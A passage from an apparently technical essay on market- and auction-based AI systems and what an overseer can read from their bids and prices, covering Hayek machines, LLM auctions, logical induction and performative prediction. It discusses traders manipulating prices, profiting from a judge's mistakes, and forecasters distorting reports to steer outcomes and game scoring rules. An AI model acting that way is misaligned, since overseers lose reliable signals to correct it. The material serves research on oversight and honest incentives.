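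Hayek machines learned to solve complicated block-stacking puzzles, but Kwee and colleagues found a recent version hard to reproduce. Their program built stacks of 20 blocks within 800 attempts when they gave it five rules already known to solve the puzzle, but it typically stopped improving at five blocks when it had to discover the rules itself.

### How bids approach the value of a state

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call the general form of these designs a "deep market". Each round has four steps:

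1. Every trader observes the current state and submits an action and a bid, which can't exceed its wealth.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner and takes its action.
3. The winner collects any reward that the action produces.
4. In the next round, the winner receives the next winner's bid.

If $b_t$ is the winning bid in round $t$ and $r_t$ is the reward, the winner gains $r_t+b_{t+1}-b_t$.

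Suppose a fault has cut off a district's electricity, and restoring the supply earns a reward of 10. Finding the fault costs 1 and repairing it costs 2. Once the fault is found, a trader that can repair it will pay up to 8 for the right to act. If several such traders compete, the price approaches 8, because at any lower price a rival could outbid the winner and still profit. A trader that can find the fault therefore expects to sell for about 8, and will pay up to 7 for the right to act first. A trader that would start repairs without looking for the fault, which works half the time, will pay only up to 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. It loses the auction, so the system looks for the fault first.

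The winning bid of 7 is the value of the initial state, which is the total reward minus costs that the system can expect if it acts well from then on. A trader that bids more than this loses money until it can no longer afford to bid so high. In equilibrium, the winning bid equals the expected sum of the next reward and the next bid, which is the same equation that defines the value of a state in reinforcement learning. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue for this equilibrium informally and leave the conditions for reaching it to future work.

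### Getting traders to bid honestly

If the winner of an auction pays its full bid, it profits only by bidding less than the state is worth to it, so bids tend to be too low. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) uses a Vickrey auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. A trader's bid then affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so it gains nothing by bidding low. The paper proves that the system acts optimally if every trader bids the full expected reward from its action, and that no trader can then gain by changing its own bid.

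The same auction also has equilibria in which the bids are badly misleading. Suppose one trader's action is worth 1 and another's is worth 2, but they bid 100 and 0. The first trader wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to win, so neither has a reason to change its bid. An overseer would see a bid of 100 for an action worth 1, and the system would keep taking the worse action.

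Chang and colleagues add an identical copy of every trader, so that none can win without close competition. In a test with four actions worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the copied traders' bids came closer to the true values than bids under the other auction rules.

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, object that identical copies compete away all their profit, so independent owners would have no reason to enter them. This matters less if one developer owns every trader. They also found that the market fails when a step has only one bidder, because that bidder offers almost nothing and the traders before it can't cover their costs and go bankrupt. With four similar but not identical bidders at each step, the market kept working under all four bidding methods they tried.

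### Auctions between language models

The traders in Gemp and colleagues' main experiments are language models. The models don't change during training, but a small network attached to each one learns to estimate the value of the current state and to choose what fraction of that value to bid. For example, a trader with an estimate of 0.80 and a fraction of 0.6 bids 0.48. An overseer who took the bid as the trader's estimate would underestimate it, but could read the 0.80 directly from the small network.

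The table compares the market with single models that plan all the steps themselves. The market's costs include running a central model that rates how relevant each trader is to the task.

| Task | System | Correct | Cost per task (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about news and other sources | Market of small models | 73.4% | 0.102 |
| | One small model | 48.4% | 0.035 |
| | One larger model | 78.8% | 1.060 |
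| Questions that require two documents | Market of small models | 85.0% | 0.344 |
| | One small model | 84.8% | 0.042 |
| | One larger model | 91.2% | 1.677 |

On the first task, the market came close to the larger model at about a tenth of the cost. On the second, it cost eight times as much as one small model and was no more accurate. The results depend heavily on how the traders learn to bid. With a standard reinforcement learning method, accuracy on the first task fell from 73.4 to 40.0 per cent, worse than one small model.

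Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, rebuilt the Hayek machine with language-model agents. The system sets each new agent's bid slightly above the highest rival bid in the first auction the agent can enter, and never changes it. The system therefore tries every agent at least once, but a bid of 5.01 shows only that some rival was bidding 5 at the time. An agent's wealth is more informative, because useless agents go bankrupt.

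On competition mathematics, the market improved from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent in its best run, but its average run reached 43.9 per cent. A single unrestricted agent using the same model scored 51.9 per cent. On financial research, the market averaged 52.5 per cent and the single agent 45.0. Removing the auction lowered the market's average to 48.0 per cent, and removing the procedure that replaces failed agents with corrected versions lowered it to 26.0. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from replacing agents rather than from the auction.

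### Trading parts of the world

In a deep market, each trader has to value the whole state of the world, including parts that its action doesn't affect. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also propose a "wide market", which divides the state into quantities of different goods, such as fuel, crane time and working transformers, so that many traders can own and change different parts at once.

In each round, every trader states how much it would pay for each possible bundle of goods, up to its wealth. The market then sets a price for each good and divides the goods so that every trader gets the bundle it prefers at those prices. Each trader pays for its new bundle and receives the market price of the goods it held before. It then transforms the goods it owns, for example by using crane time to repair a power line, and collects any reward they produce. The traders' combined goods are the state for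 the next round.

A trader can use the prices of its outputs to work out what to offer for its inputs. If one more hour of crane time lets it repair half a line, and a repaired line sells for 40, it will pay up to 20 for the hour. Repeating this calculation from the final rewards back to the raw inputs is equivalent to backpropagation, the standard method of calculating how to adjust a neural network's weights.

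These prices measure how much each good contributes to reward. A high price for a spare transformer might mean traders expect a failure, or only that spares are scarce. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh report no experiments with either kind of market. They acknowledge that trying out huge numbers of simple traders is less efficient than backpropagation, which calculates the direction in which to change each weight.

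### Testing what traders promise

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) prove that an auction-based agent has a formal guarantee similar to logical induction's. In each of a series of decisions, their boundedly rational inductive agent chooses from a finite list of options, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The traders are called hypotheses, and each recommends an option and promises a reward.

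The agent has to meet two conditions. The first is that it doesn't overestimate its rewards in the long run. If $e_t$ is its estimate for decision $t$ and $r_t$ is the reward it receives, then

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\le 0.$$

An agent could meet this condition by always estimating 0 and choosing badly. The second condition, called coverage, prevents that. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent needs evidence for rejecting it. The agent must therefore follow the hypothesis's recommendations on some set $M$ of test decisions. If $h_t$ is the promised reward, the hypothesis's record after $T$ decisions is

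$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t-h_t),$$

and on the decisions where the agent rejects the hypothesis, this record must fall without limit. An agent that always estimates 0 fails the test, because a hypothesis that reliably promises and delivers 0.6 keeps a record of 0.

An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis recommends an action and bids the reward it promises, or its entire wealth if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that wins with a bid of 0.9 loses 0.4 if the reward is 0.5. Every hypothesis also gets a small regular allowance, so even one that has lost all its money can eventually bid again.

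A larger allowance lets a hypothesis save for a high bid sooner, but it also raises the limit on the agent's average overestimate. In the paper's example, hypothesis $i$ receives $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$. Over 1,000 rounds, the allowances of all hypotheses add up to about 12.3, which limits the average overestimate to about 0.012. But if the tenth hypothesis never won an auction, it would need about $3\times10^{21}$ rounds to save enough to bid 0.5. With an allowance of $1/(\sqrt n\,i^2)$, it would need only about 660 rounds, but the limit on the average overestimate after 1,000 rounds would rise to 0.10.

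The auction takes far less computation than logical induction's search for prices, because the agent only has to find the highest bid. If the hypotheses must all run within a given time limit, the agent needs only slightly more time than that. It needs the extra time because otherwise a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option with a promise of 1, and never be tested.

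The main guarantee is that if an efficient program can always find an option with a reward of at least $L_t$, and can compute $L_t$, then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of $L_t$. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and estimates its reward as exactly $L_t$. The reward is never below this estimate, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's own estimates are therefore at least $L_t$. Since the agent doesn't overestimate in the long run, its rewards must on average be that high too.

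A similar result covers unpredictable rewards. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a fixed payment $x$ and a share that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of pi is 1. If no feasible method predicts the digits, the agent learns to take the share when $x$ is below 0.5 and the payment when $x$ is above it. But these guarantees apply only in the limit and concern only the immediate reward from each decision.

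### What an overseer can learn from a bid

At best, a bid shows how much reward a trader expects, and different beliefs can lead to the same expectation. Suppose a grid controller earns 1 for a normal day, 0.9 for a day that requires expensive overtime, and 0 for a day on which a hospital loses power. A trader might bid 0.9 for a schedule it is certain will require overtime, or for one it thinks has a 10 per cent chance of cutting off the hospital and a 90 per cent chance of a normal day. The overseer can't tell from the bid which of these the trader believes. If the reward were 1 when the hospital kept its power and 0 otherwise, an honest bid would be the trader's probability that the hospital keeps its power, given the schedule.

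Traders can also act on information that doesn't affect their bids. Kwee and colleagues gave a Hayek machine a small maze with two places that looked identical but required opposite moves. It learned to use one bit of memory to record which side it had started from. All the bids converged to 100, the reward for reaching the food, so they were the same on both sides of the maze. An overseer could have used the memory bit, but not the bids, to tell where the system was.

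A designer could run a market in sentences alongside the auction and let bidders see its prices. Bidders that used the prices well would earn more, but the winning bidder could still ignore them. As with a hard-wired policy, a separate rule could block any schedule for which the market put a high price on a hospital outage, but then the auction alone would no longer decide what the system does.

The pi example suggests that an overseer could repeatedly offer the agent a choice between a share in a sentence and a fixed payment, varying the payment to find where the agent switches. If the bets settle, this could reveal the agent's credence in sentences of that kind. However, the hypothesis that wins these bets may differ from the one that wins the auctions for schedules, so the agent could bet on one belief and run the grid on another. Oesterheld and colleagues also leave open whether a modified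 criterion could guarantee the kind of coherence that logical induction provides.

### A neural network rewritten as a market

A system can have the form of a market without having readable beliefs. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a deep market can reproduce any fully connected ReLU network, in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and replaces negative results with 0.

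In the market version, the state is the list of numbers entering a layer, and each trader's only action is to apply one fixed set of weights and constants. The designer gives money only to traders whose weights and constants match those of a layer in the original network. These traders win the auctions in layer order until the market produces the network's output. Each can win with any positive bid because it has no funded rivals.

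An overseer of a 50-layer network would get 50 bids that might not mean anything, and everything the network had learned would still be in its weights.

### Correcting a system by adding traders

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue that markets could still help with alignment because they are easy to modify. They connect this to what Abram Demski calls "complete feedback", meaning that a trainer can make any change they want to the system. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the trainer supplies only rewards, and many internal strategies can earn the same rewards. In a logical inductor, the trainer could add a trader that computes another trader's orders and places the opposite ones. An overseer who found a trader that profits from a judge's mistakes could immediately cancel that trader's influence this way.

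Demski considers complete feedback necessary for safety but not sufficient. The trainer still has to recognise what needs correcting, and a trader might gain influence by manipulating the trainer. The first difficulty appears in the market version of a neural network, where the trainer can replace any layer but still has to know what to change. Anyone with access to an ordinary network's weights has the same difficulty.

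Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh claim that one could improve any part of a learning system, even the settings that control its training, by adding a trader that profits if changing that part helps. They acknowledge that the claim needs formal results and depends on well-designed incentives. They also suggest replacing the reward with people who bid for the states they want, which might help combine feedback from people who disagree.

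Corrections are harder in an auction than in a logical inductor, because a trader can't cancel a rival's bid, only outbid it. Suppose a dangerous schedule earns an average reward of 0.97, because the reward doesn't count the danger, and its trader bids almost that much. The overseer adds a trader with a safe schedule that earns 0.90. To win, the new trader has to bid about 0.97, so it loses about 0.07 each time and eventually runs out of money unless the overseer keeps funding it. Removing the dangerous trader would help only until another one discovered the same schedule. To make the correction last, the overseer has to change the reward, which requires knowing what the reward leaves out.

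## Prices about the system's own prices and actions

Some of an overseer's most useful questions are about the system itself. Asking "What will you believe next week?" helps the overseer decide whether to wait before acting on a price, and asking "Will you run this schedule?" helps them find out whether there is anything to stop. A logical inductor can price sentences about itself because its algorithm is a program, and the language of arithmetic can describe what a program outputs. But the price of a sentence about the system can help make that sentence true or false.

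### Sentences about today's and tomorrow's prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to price sentences about its own prices. Let $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$ be sentences that a program can list efficiently. Let $a_n$ and $b_n$ be the ends of an interval, which may depend on the market's prices through an efficient, continuous formula. The introspection theorem states that for any efficiently computable margins $\delta_n>0$ that shrink to 0, there are errors $\varepsilon_n>0$ that also shrink to 0, such that on every day $n$:

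- If $P_n(\phi_n)$ is between $a_n+\delta_n$ and $b_n-\delta_n$, the price of "$a_n<P_n(\phi_n)<b_n$" is above $1-\varepsilon_n$.
- If $P_n(\phi_n)$ is not between $a_n-\delta_n$ and $b_n+\delta_n$, the price of that sentence is below $\varepsilon_n$.

Suppose an overseer asks every day whether the price of "tonight's schedule causes an outage" is between 0.2 and 0.3. Once the market has learned the pattern, its answer is close to 1 if the outage price is 0.25 and close to 0 if it is 0.4. If the outage price is 0.2000001, it may fall within the margin around 0.2, where the theorem guarantees nothing.

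An overseer can look up today's outage price, so introspection matters more for rules that depend on prices. Suppose a fixed rule vetoes a schedule if the price of an outage, given that the schedule runs, is above 0.01. "The rule will veto tonight's schedule" is then a claim about prices, and the market learns to price it near 1 when the rule will veto the schedule and near 0 when it won't, except when the outage price is very close to 0.01.

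For questions about later prices, Garrabrant and colleagues define the market's expectation of a quantity $X$ between 0 and 1 as an average of $n$ prices:

$$E_n(X)=\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}P_n(\text{“}X>i/n\text{”}).$$

If the market is certain on day 10 that $X$ is 0.35, the prices for the thresholds 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are 1 and the other six are 0, so the expectation is 0.4. Later days use finer thresholds. Let $f(n)$ be a day after day $n$, with a date that a program can compute in time polynomial in $f(n)$. The theorem called "no expected net update" states that

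$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\Bigl(P_n(\phi_n)-E_n(\text{“}P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\text{”})\Bigr)=0.$$

Today's price equals the average of the prices the market expects later, but it can still change a great deal. A price of 0.3 is consistent with a 40 per cent chance that tomorrow's price will be 0.6 and a 60 per cent chance that it will be 0.1. An overseer could ask for the price of the claim that tomorrow's outage price will be above 0.5. A price of 0.4 for that claim would be a good reason to wait a day before approving the schedule.

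Like the coherence theorems, these results hold only in the limit, over lists of sentences that a program can write down efficiently, and they guarantee nothing about a single query. They also concern the prices the algorithm would produce without interference. If developers add a trader tonight, the price the system shows tomorrow may differ from the one described by today's sentence about it.

### "My price today is below 0.8"

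Self-reference seems to threaten all this. A standard technique from Gödel's work makes it possible to write a sentence $\chi_n$ that is true exactly when $P_n(\chi_n)<p$, for any fraction $p$ between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}P_n(\chi_n)=p,$$

a result they call paradox resistance. If $p$ is 0.8, the sentence is in effect "my price today is below 0.8", and its price tends to 0.8.

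No price can correctly forecast the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 0.8". If the price stayed at 0.7, the sentence would be true and a share would be worth 1, so traders could gain 0.3 on every share they bought. If it stayed at 0.9, the sentence would be false and a share would be worth nothing, so traders could gain 0.9 on every share they sold. The price therefore has to approach 0.8.

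The price can't be exactly 0.8 every day either, because the sentence would then always be false and sellers would gain 0.8 per share. Instead, the price has to be slightly below 0.8 on most days. If it is below 0.8 on 800 days out of 1,000, a trader that buys one share every day pays about 800 in total and receives 800, so it makes no profit. If the sentence were true on 90 per cent of days in the long run, buying every day would be profitable.

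A trader would profit every day if it could buy whenever the price was below 0.8 and sell otherwise. It can't do this because its order must vary continuously with the price, so it can't jump from buying to selling at a single point. Suppose a trader's order changes at a steady rate from buying one share at 0.79 to selling one at 0.81. At a price of 0.799999, it buys only a ten-thousandth of a share and gains 0.00002. A steeper formula would gain more at that price, but MarketMaker could set a price even closer to 0.8.

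Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to a person whose friend owns a precise brain scanner, and who must give a credence in the claim "at 10 a.m. tomorrow, your credence in this claim will be below 80 per cent". The claim becomes false if the person grows too confident in it and true if they grow more doubtful, so their credence settles so close to 80 per cent that they can't tell what the scanner will show. An overseer, like the friend, can find out whether such a claim about the market is true by reading the price to enough decimal places, although the market's own credence in it is only about 0.8.

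### Trust in later prices

Paradoxical sentences also complicate the question of whether the market trusts its own later prices. Ideally, if the market learned that its price for an outage would be above 0.95 next week, it would already give the outage at least 0.95. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this with a gradual threshold. Let $\mathrm{Ind}_\delta(x>p)$ be 0 when $x$ is at most $p$, 1 when $x$ is at least $p+\delta$, and rise in a straight line in between. Let $\mathbf 1(\phi)$ be 1 if $\phi$ is true and 0 if it is false, and write $w_n$ for $\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}(P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)>p_n)$. The self-trust theorem states that

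$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\Bigl(E_n(\text{“}\mathbf 1(\phi_n)\,w_n\text{”})-p_n\,E_n(\text{“}w_n\text{”})\Bigr)\ge 0,$$

where a program can compute the margins $\delta_n>0$ efficiently and $p_n$ may depend on the market's prices. Roughly, given that the later price will be above $p_n$, the market's current credence is at least $p_n$, even if its unconditional price today is low.

With a sharp threshold the theorem would be false. Let $\phi_n$ be "this sentence's price on day $f(n)$ is below 0.8". Whenever the later price is 0.8 or more, $\phi_n$ is false, so the first expectation is 0. But the market assigns a probability of about 0.2 to the later price being 0.8 or more, so the second term would be about 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the difference would be negative. With the gradual threshold, a price that exceeds 0.8 by much less than $\delta_n$ gets almost no weight. Both terms are then close to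 0 and the theorem holds.

The answer therefore depends on the exact wording of the query. If an overseer asks for the credence in this sentence given that its later price is exactly 0.8, the answer should be close to 0, but if the condition is that the later price is extremely close to 0.8, the answer should be about 0.8.

### When the price decides the action

Suppose a grid controller starts a backup line exactly when the price of "the controller starts the backup line today" is below 0.5. This is another version of the paradoxical sentence, so its price tends to 0.5, and an overseer can learn almost nothing from it about what the controller will do. Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) suggests that some free agents can't always be predicted, even by someone who has full information about them and knows that they don't choose at random. An agent that sees each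 prediction and does the opposite is a simple example.

An alarm that prompts people to act can leave a market with no correct price. Suppose a hospital has a 0.4 chance of losing power on a given day if engineers do nothing and a 0.01 chance if they intervene, and they intervene whenever the market's price for an outage is above 0.1. Any price above 0.1 is then too high, because the engineers intervene and the chance falls to 0.01, and any other price is too low, because they do nothing and the chance stays at 0.4. If the market is right on average, its price will stay close to 0.1, so an overseer who reads it will be reading the engineers' own threshold. The engineers will intervene on about 77 per cent of days, because 0.77 × 0.01 + 0.23 × 0.4 is about 0.1.

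If the controller instead starts the line exactly when the price is above 0.5, the two self-confirming prices are 0 and 1, because the controller leaves the line off at 0 and starts it at 1. A trader that knows the rule might sell one share at 0.49 or below, buy one at 0.51 or above, and change its order smoothly in between. It can't profit at a price of 0 or 1, so MarketMaker would accept either. MarketMaker would also accept 0.5, where this trader orders nothing, but the controller leaves the line off at that price, so other traders could profit by selling.

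The backup line may therefore start or stay off depending on whether MarketMaker's search tries 0 or 1 first. Two systems with the same traders, evidence and rule could act in opposite ways, and an overseer would read a perfectly accurate price in both.

Self-confirming prices also remove the usual cost of manipulation. In the earlier example with the logarithmic rule, a trader that moved a price from 0.5 to 0.99 expected to lose 161. If the controller starts the line because the price is high, the same trader gains 68, so a trader that wanted the line to start would profit from raising the price.

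### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Forecasts that affect the outcome they predict are common outside AI too. A traffic warning sends drivers down another road, and a prediction of inflation changes what people buy. Perdomo and colleagues named this "performative prediction" in 2020. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a two-step cycle in which developers fit a model to data and deploying the model then changes the data.

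*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which people adapted their behaviour to an AI's predictions and so made the predictions more accurate. The 201 participants made the same kind of choice five times and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. Accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although the prediction method never changed. An overseer who saw only the track record might conclude that the AI had improved.

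Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what a forecaster has an incentive to report in such cases. They call a forecast a fixed point if the event has exactly the forecast probability once people have heard the forecast. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it reports probability $p$, the probability of a run becomes

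$$q=p-\tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so three quite different forecasts are all accurate.

One might hope that paying for accuracy would at least lead to one of the accurate forecasts. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, reward honest reports when the forecaster can't affect the outcome. For a report of $p$ and a resulting probability of $q$, the expected Brier penalty is

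$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The first term measures the error, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. A forecaster with some influence over the event can accept a larger error to make it more predictable.

For example, suppose the only accurate forecast is 0.7, and a forecast of $p$ makes the event's probability $q=0.7+\alpha(p-0.7)$, where $\alpha$ measures the forecaster's influence. The accurate forecast has an expected penalty of 0.21 whatever the value of $\alpha$. The table shows the forecast with the lowest expected penalty.

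| Influence $\alpha$ | Best report | Resulting probability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.210 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.210 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.207 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.201 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.180 |

With an influence of 0.4, the forecaster does best by claiming certainty about an event that happens only 82 per cent of the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some cases. For a broad class of randomly chosen relationships between forecast and outcome, the best report is almost never exactly accurate, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. They also limit how wrong it can be. Let $G(p)$ be the expected score of an accurate forecast of $p$, and let $L$ be the largest change in the resulting probability per unit change in the forecast. For a yes-or-no event, the best report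 satisfies

$$|p-q|\le L\,\frac{|G'(p)|}{G''(p)}.$$

For the Brier score, the right-hand side is $L\,|p-\tfrac12|$, so the error is at most $L/2$. If $L$ is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the report is within $\frac{L}{1-L}|p-\tfrac12|$ of it. In the table, $L$ equals $\alpha$, and the errors equal $L\,|p-\tfrac12|$ until the report reaches 1.

A designer can reduce the error by choosing a rule for which $G'/G''$ is small. If $G(p)=e^{Kp}$, the ratio is $1/K$, so raising $K$ can make the error arbitrarily small. But the penalty for a small mistake is proportional to $G''(p)$, which grows exponentially with $p$. To keep the error within 0.01 when $L$ is 0.5, $K$ must be at least 50. At $K=50$, a small mistake near 0.75 is penalized about 72 billion times as much as one near 0.25, so mistakes at lower probabilities would have almost no effect on training. Oesterheld and colleagues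 prove that any rule this accurate must have stakes that vary exponentially. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the influence is small, the smallest error a rule can guarantee is at least roughly proportional to it.

Market forecasts are more accurate if no trader holds a large share of the money. Oesterheld and colleagues model traders who are each scored on a forecast, with the price being the average forecast weighted by wealth. In equilibrium, a trader with a fraction $w$ of the money is wrong by at most $w$ times the limit for a single forecaster. Under the Brier score, each of 100 equally rich traders is within $0.005L$ of the resulting probability, while a trader with half the money could be wrong by up to $0.25L$. In a market with one such trader, the small traders' forecasts may be more accurate than the price. An overseer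 could read those forecasts instead, but if people started acting on them, the small traders would gain the same influence over the outcome that made the large trader unreliable.

### Removing the reward for influence

Training can avoid rewarding a forecaster for influencing outcomes if it adjusts each forecast towards the observed outcome and treats that outcome's probability as fixed. Under suitable conditions, such training converges to a fixed point. In the bank example, forecasts that start below 0.6 move towards 0.1, and those that start above 0.6 move towards 0.9. Both end points are accurate, and the method does not favour the one without a bank run. However, a developer who then selects the training run with the best total score does reward influence.

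Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation of yes-or-no events. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, start with the self-defeating case and recommend asking for forecasts conditional on the response. In the hospital example, the price of an outage is 0.4 given no intervention and 0.01 given intervention, whatever the market displays. This works if the price affects the outage only through the engineers' decision and no hidden factor affects both. But if the engineers always intervene, bets on "no intervention" never settle.

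Even when correct conditional forecasts exist, ordinary scoring may not reward them. A forecaster can gain by giving a false forecast for one option so that people choose another, as in the solar and wind example. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule avoids such problems for every way people might respond to a forecast.

One of their remedies penalises the error but not the unpredictability of the event. Suppose the forecast was $p$ on $n$ comparable days, and the event happened on a fraction $\hat p$ of them. The penalty is

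$$(\hat p-p)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

The second term removes the part of the gap that chance alone would produce, so on average the penalty equals the true squared error $(p-q)^2$. In the last row of the earlier table, the average penalty is now 0.032 for claiming certainty and zero for the accurate forecast of 0.7. The method needs at least two outcomes for each response that occurs, so it can't score a forecast about a schedule that will run only once.

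Zero-sum competition between predictors avoids that requirement, because none of them can gain by making an event more predictable. *Joint Scoring Rules* also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can guarantee honesty about the best action. In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, a predictor trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the choice, and its forecasts across all actions became less accurate. Predictors trained to compete kept improving, and competition also reduced steering that a model had already learned. The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities, which traders in a real market would not.

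### Whether an agent can bet on its own choice

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can assign probabilities to its possible actions while it is still deciding between them. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that it can't. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz sets out and criticises two of their arguments.

If a credence is a fair betting price, an agent has no credence in its own choice, because it can bet and then choose the outcome that pays. Suppose an agent prefers schedule B to schedule A by 0.1 units, and someone offers it a share that pays 1 if it runs A. It would buy at any price below 0.9. At 0.5, for example, it would gain 0.5 on the bet and lose 0.1 by running A. But it would also sell the share at any price above 0, because it could then run B and keep the money. No single price is therefore fair, and the 0.9 limit reflects how much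 the agent prefers B, not how likely it is to run A.

The second argument is that such credences would be useless, because an agent should choose its actions by what they would achieve, not by how likely it is to take them. Rabinowicz also distinguishes the weaker claim that a deliberating agent can't be certain what it will do from the stronger claim that it can't assign any probability to what it will do. Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* defends the stronger claim in reply.

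Alan Hájek rejects it in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), which answers the main arguments for it and suggests many theoretical roles for credences about one's own options. An agent's difficulty in betting on its own choice may show only that betting measures this credence poorly, because the bet changes what the agent has reason to do.

The betting argument has less force against a market whose traders are separate from the policy. A trader that can't choose the schedule can still bet on which one the policy will run, and the policy gains nothing from the bet. If the policy is a simple rule about prices, the introspection theorem guarantees good forecasts in the limit, except near ties. The argument applies to auction-based systems in which the winning trader acts. If that trader could also buy shares in "the backup line starts today", it might start the line just to collect the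 payout, so a designer would have to stop traders from betting on their own actions.

The argument from uselessness suggests that designers should keep the policy from using the price of its own action, so that the price can't become self-fulfilling or self-defeating through the policy. The controller can compare conditional prices for the outcomes and leave the price of "the controller runs A" for the overseer to read. The chicken rule breaks this separation because it makes an agent take any action whose price falls to 0. Testing actions at random can preserve it, because the policy can choose when to test an action without using that action's price.
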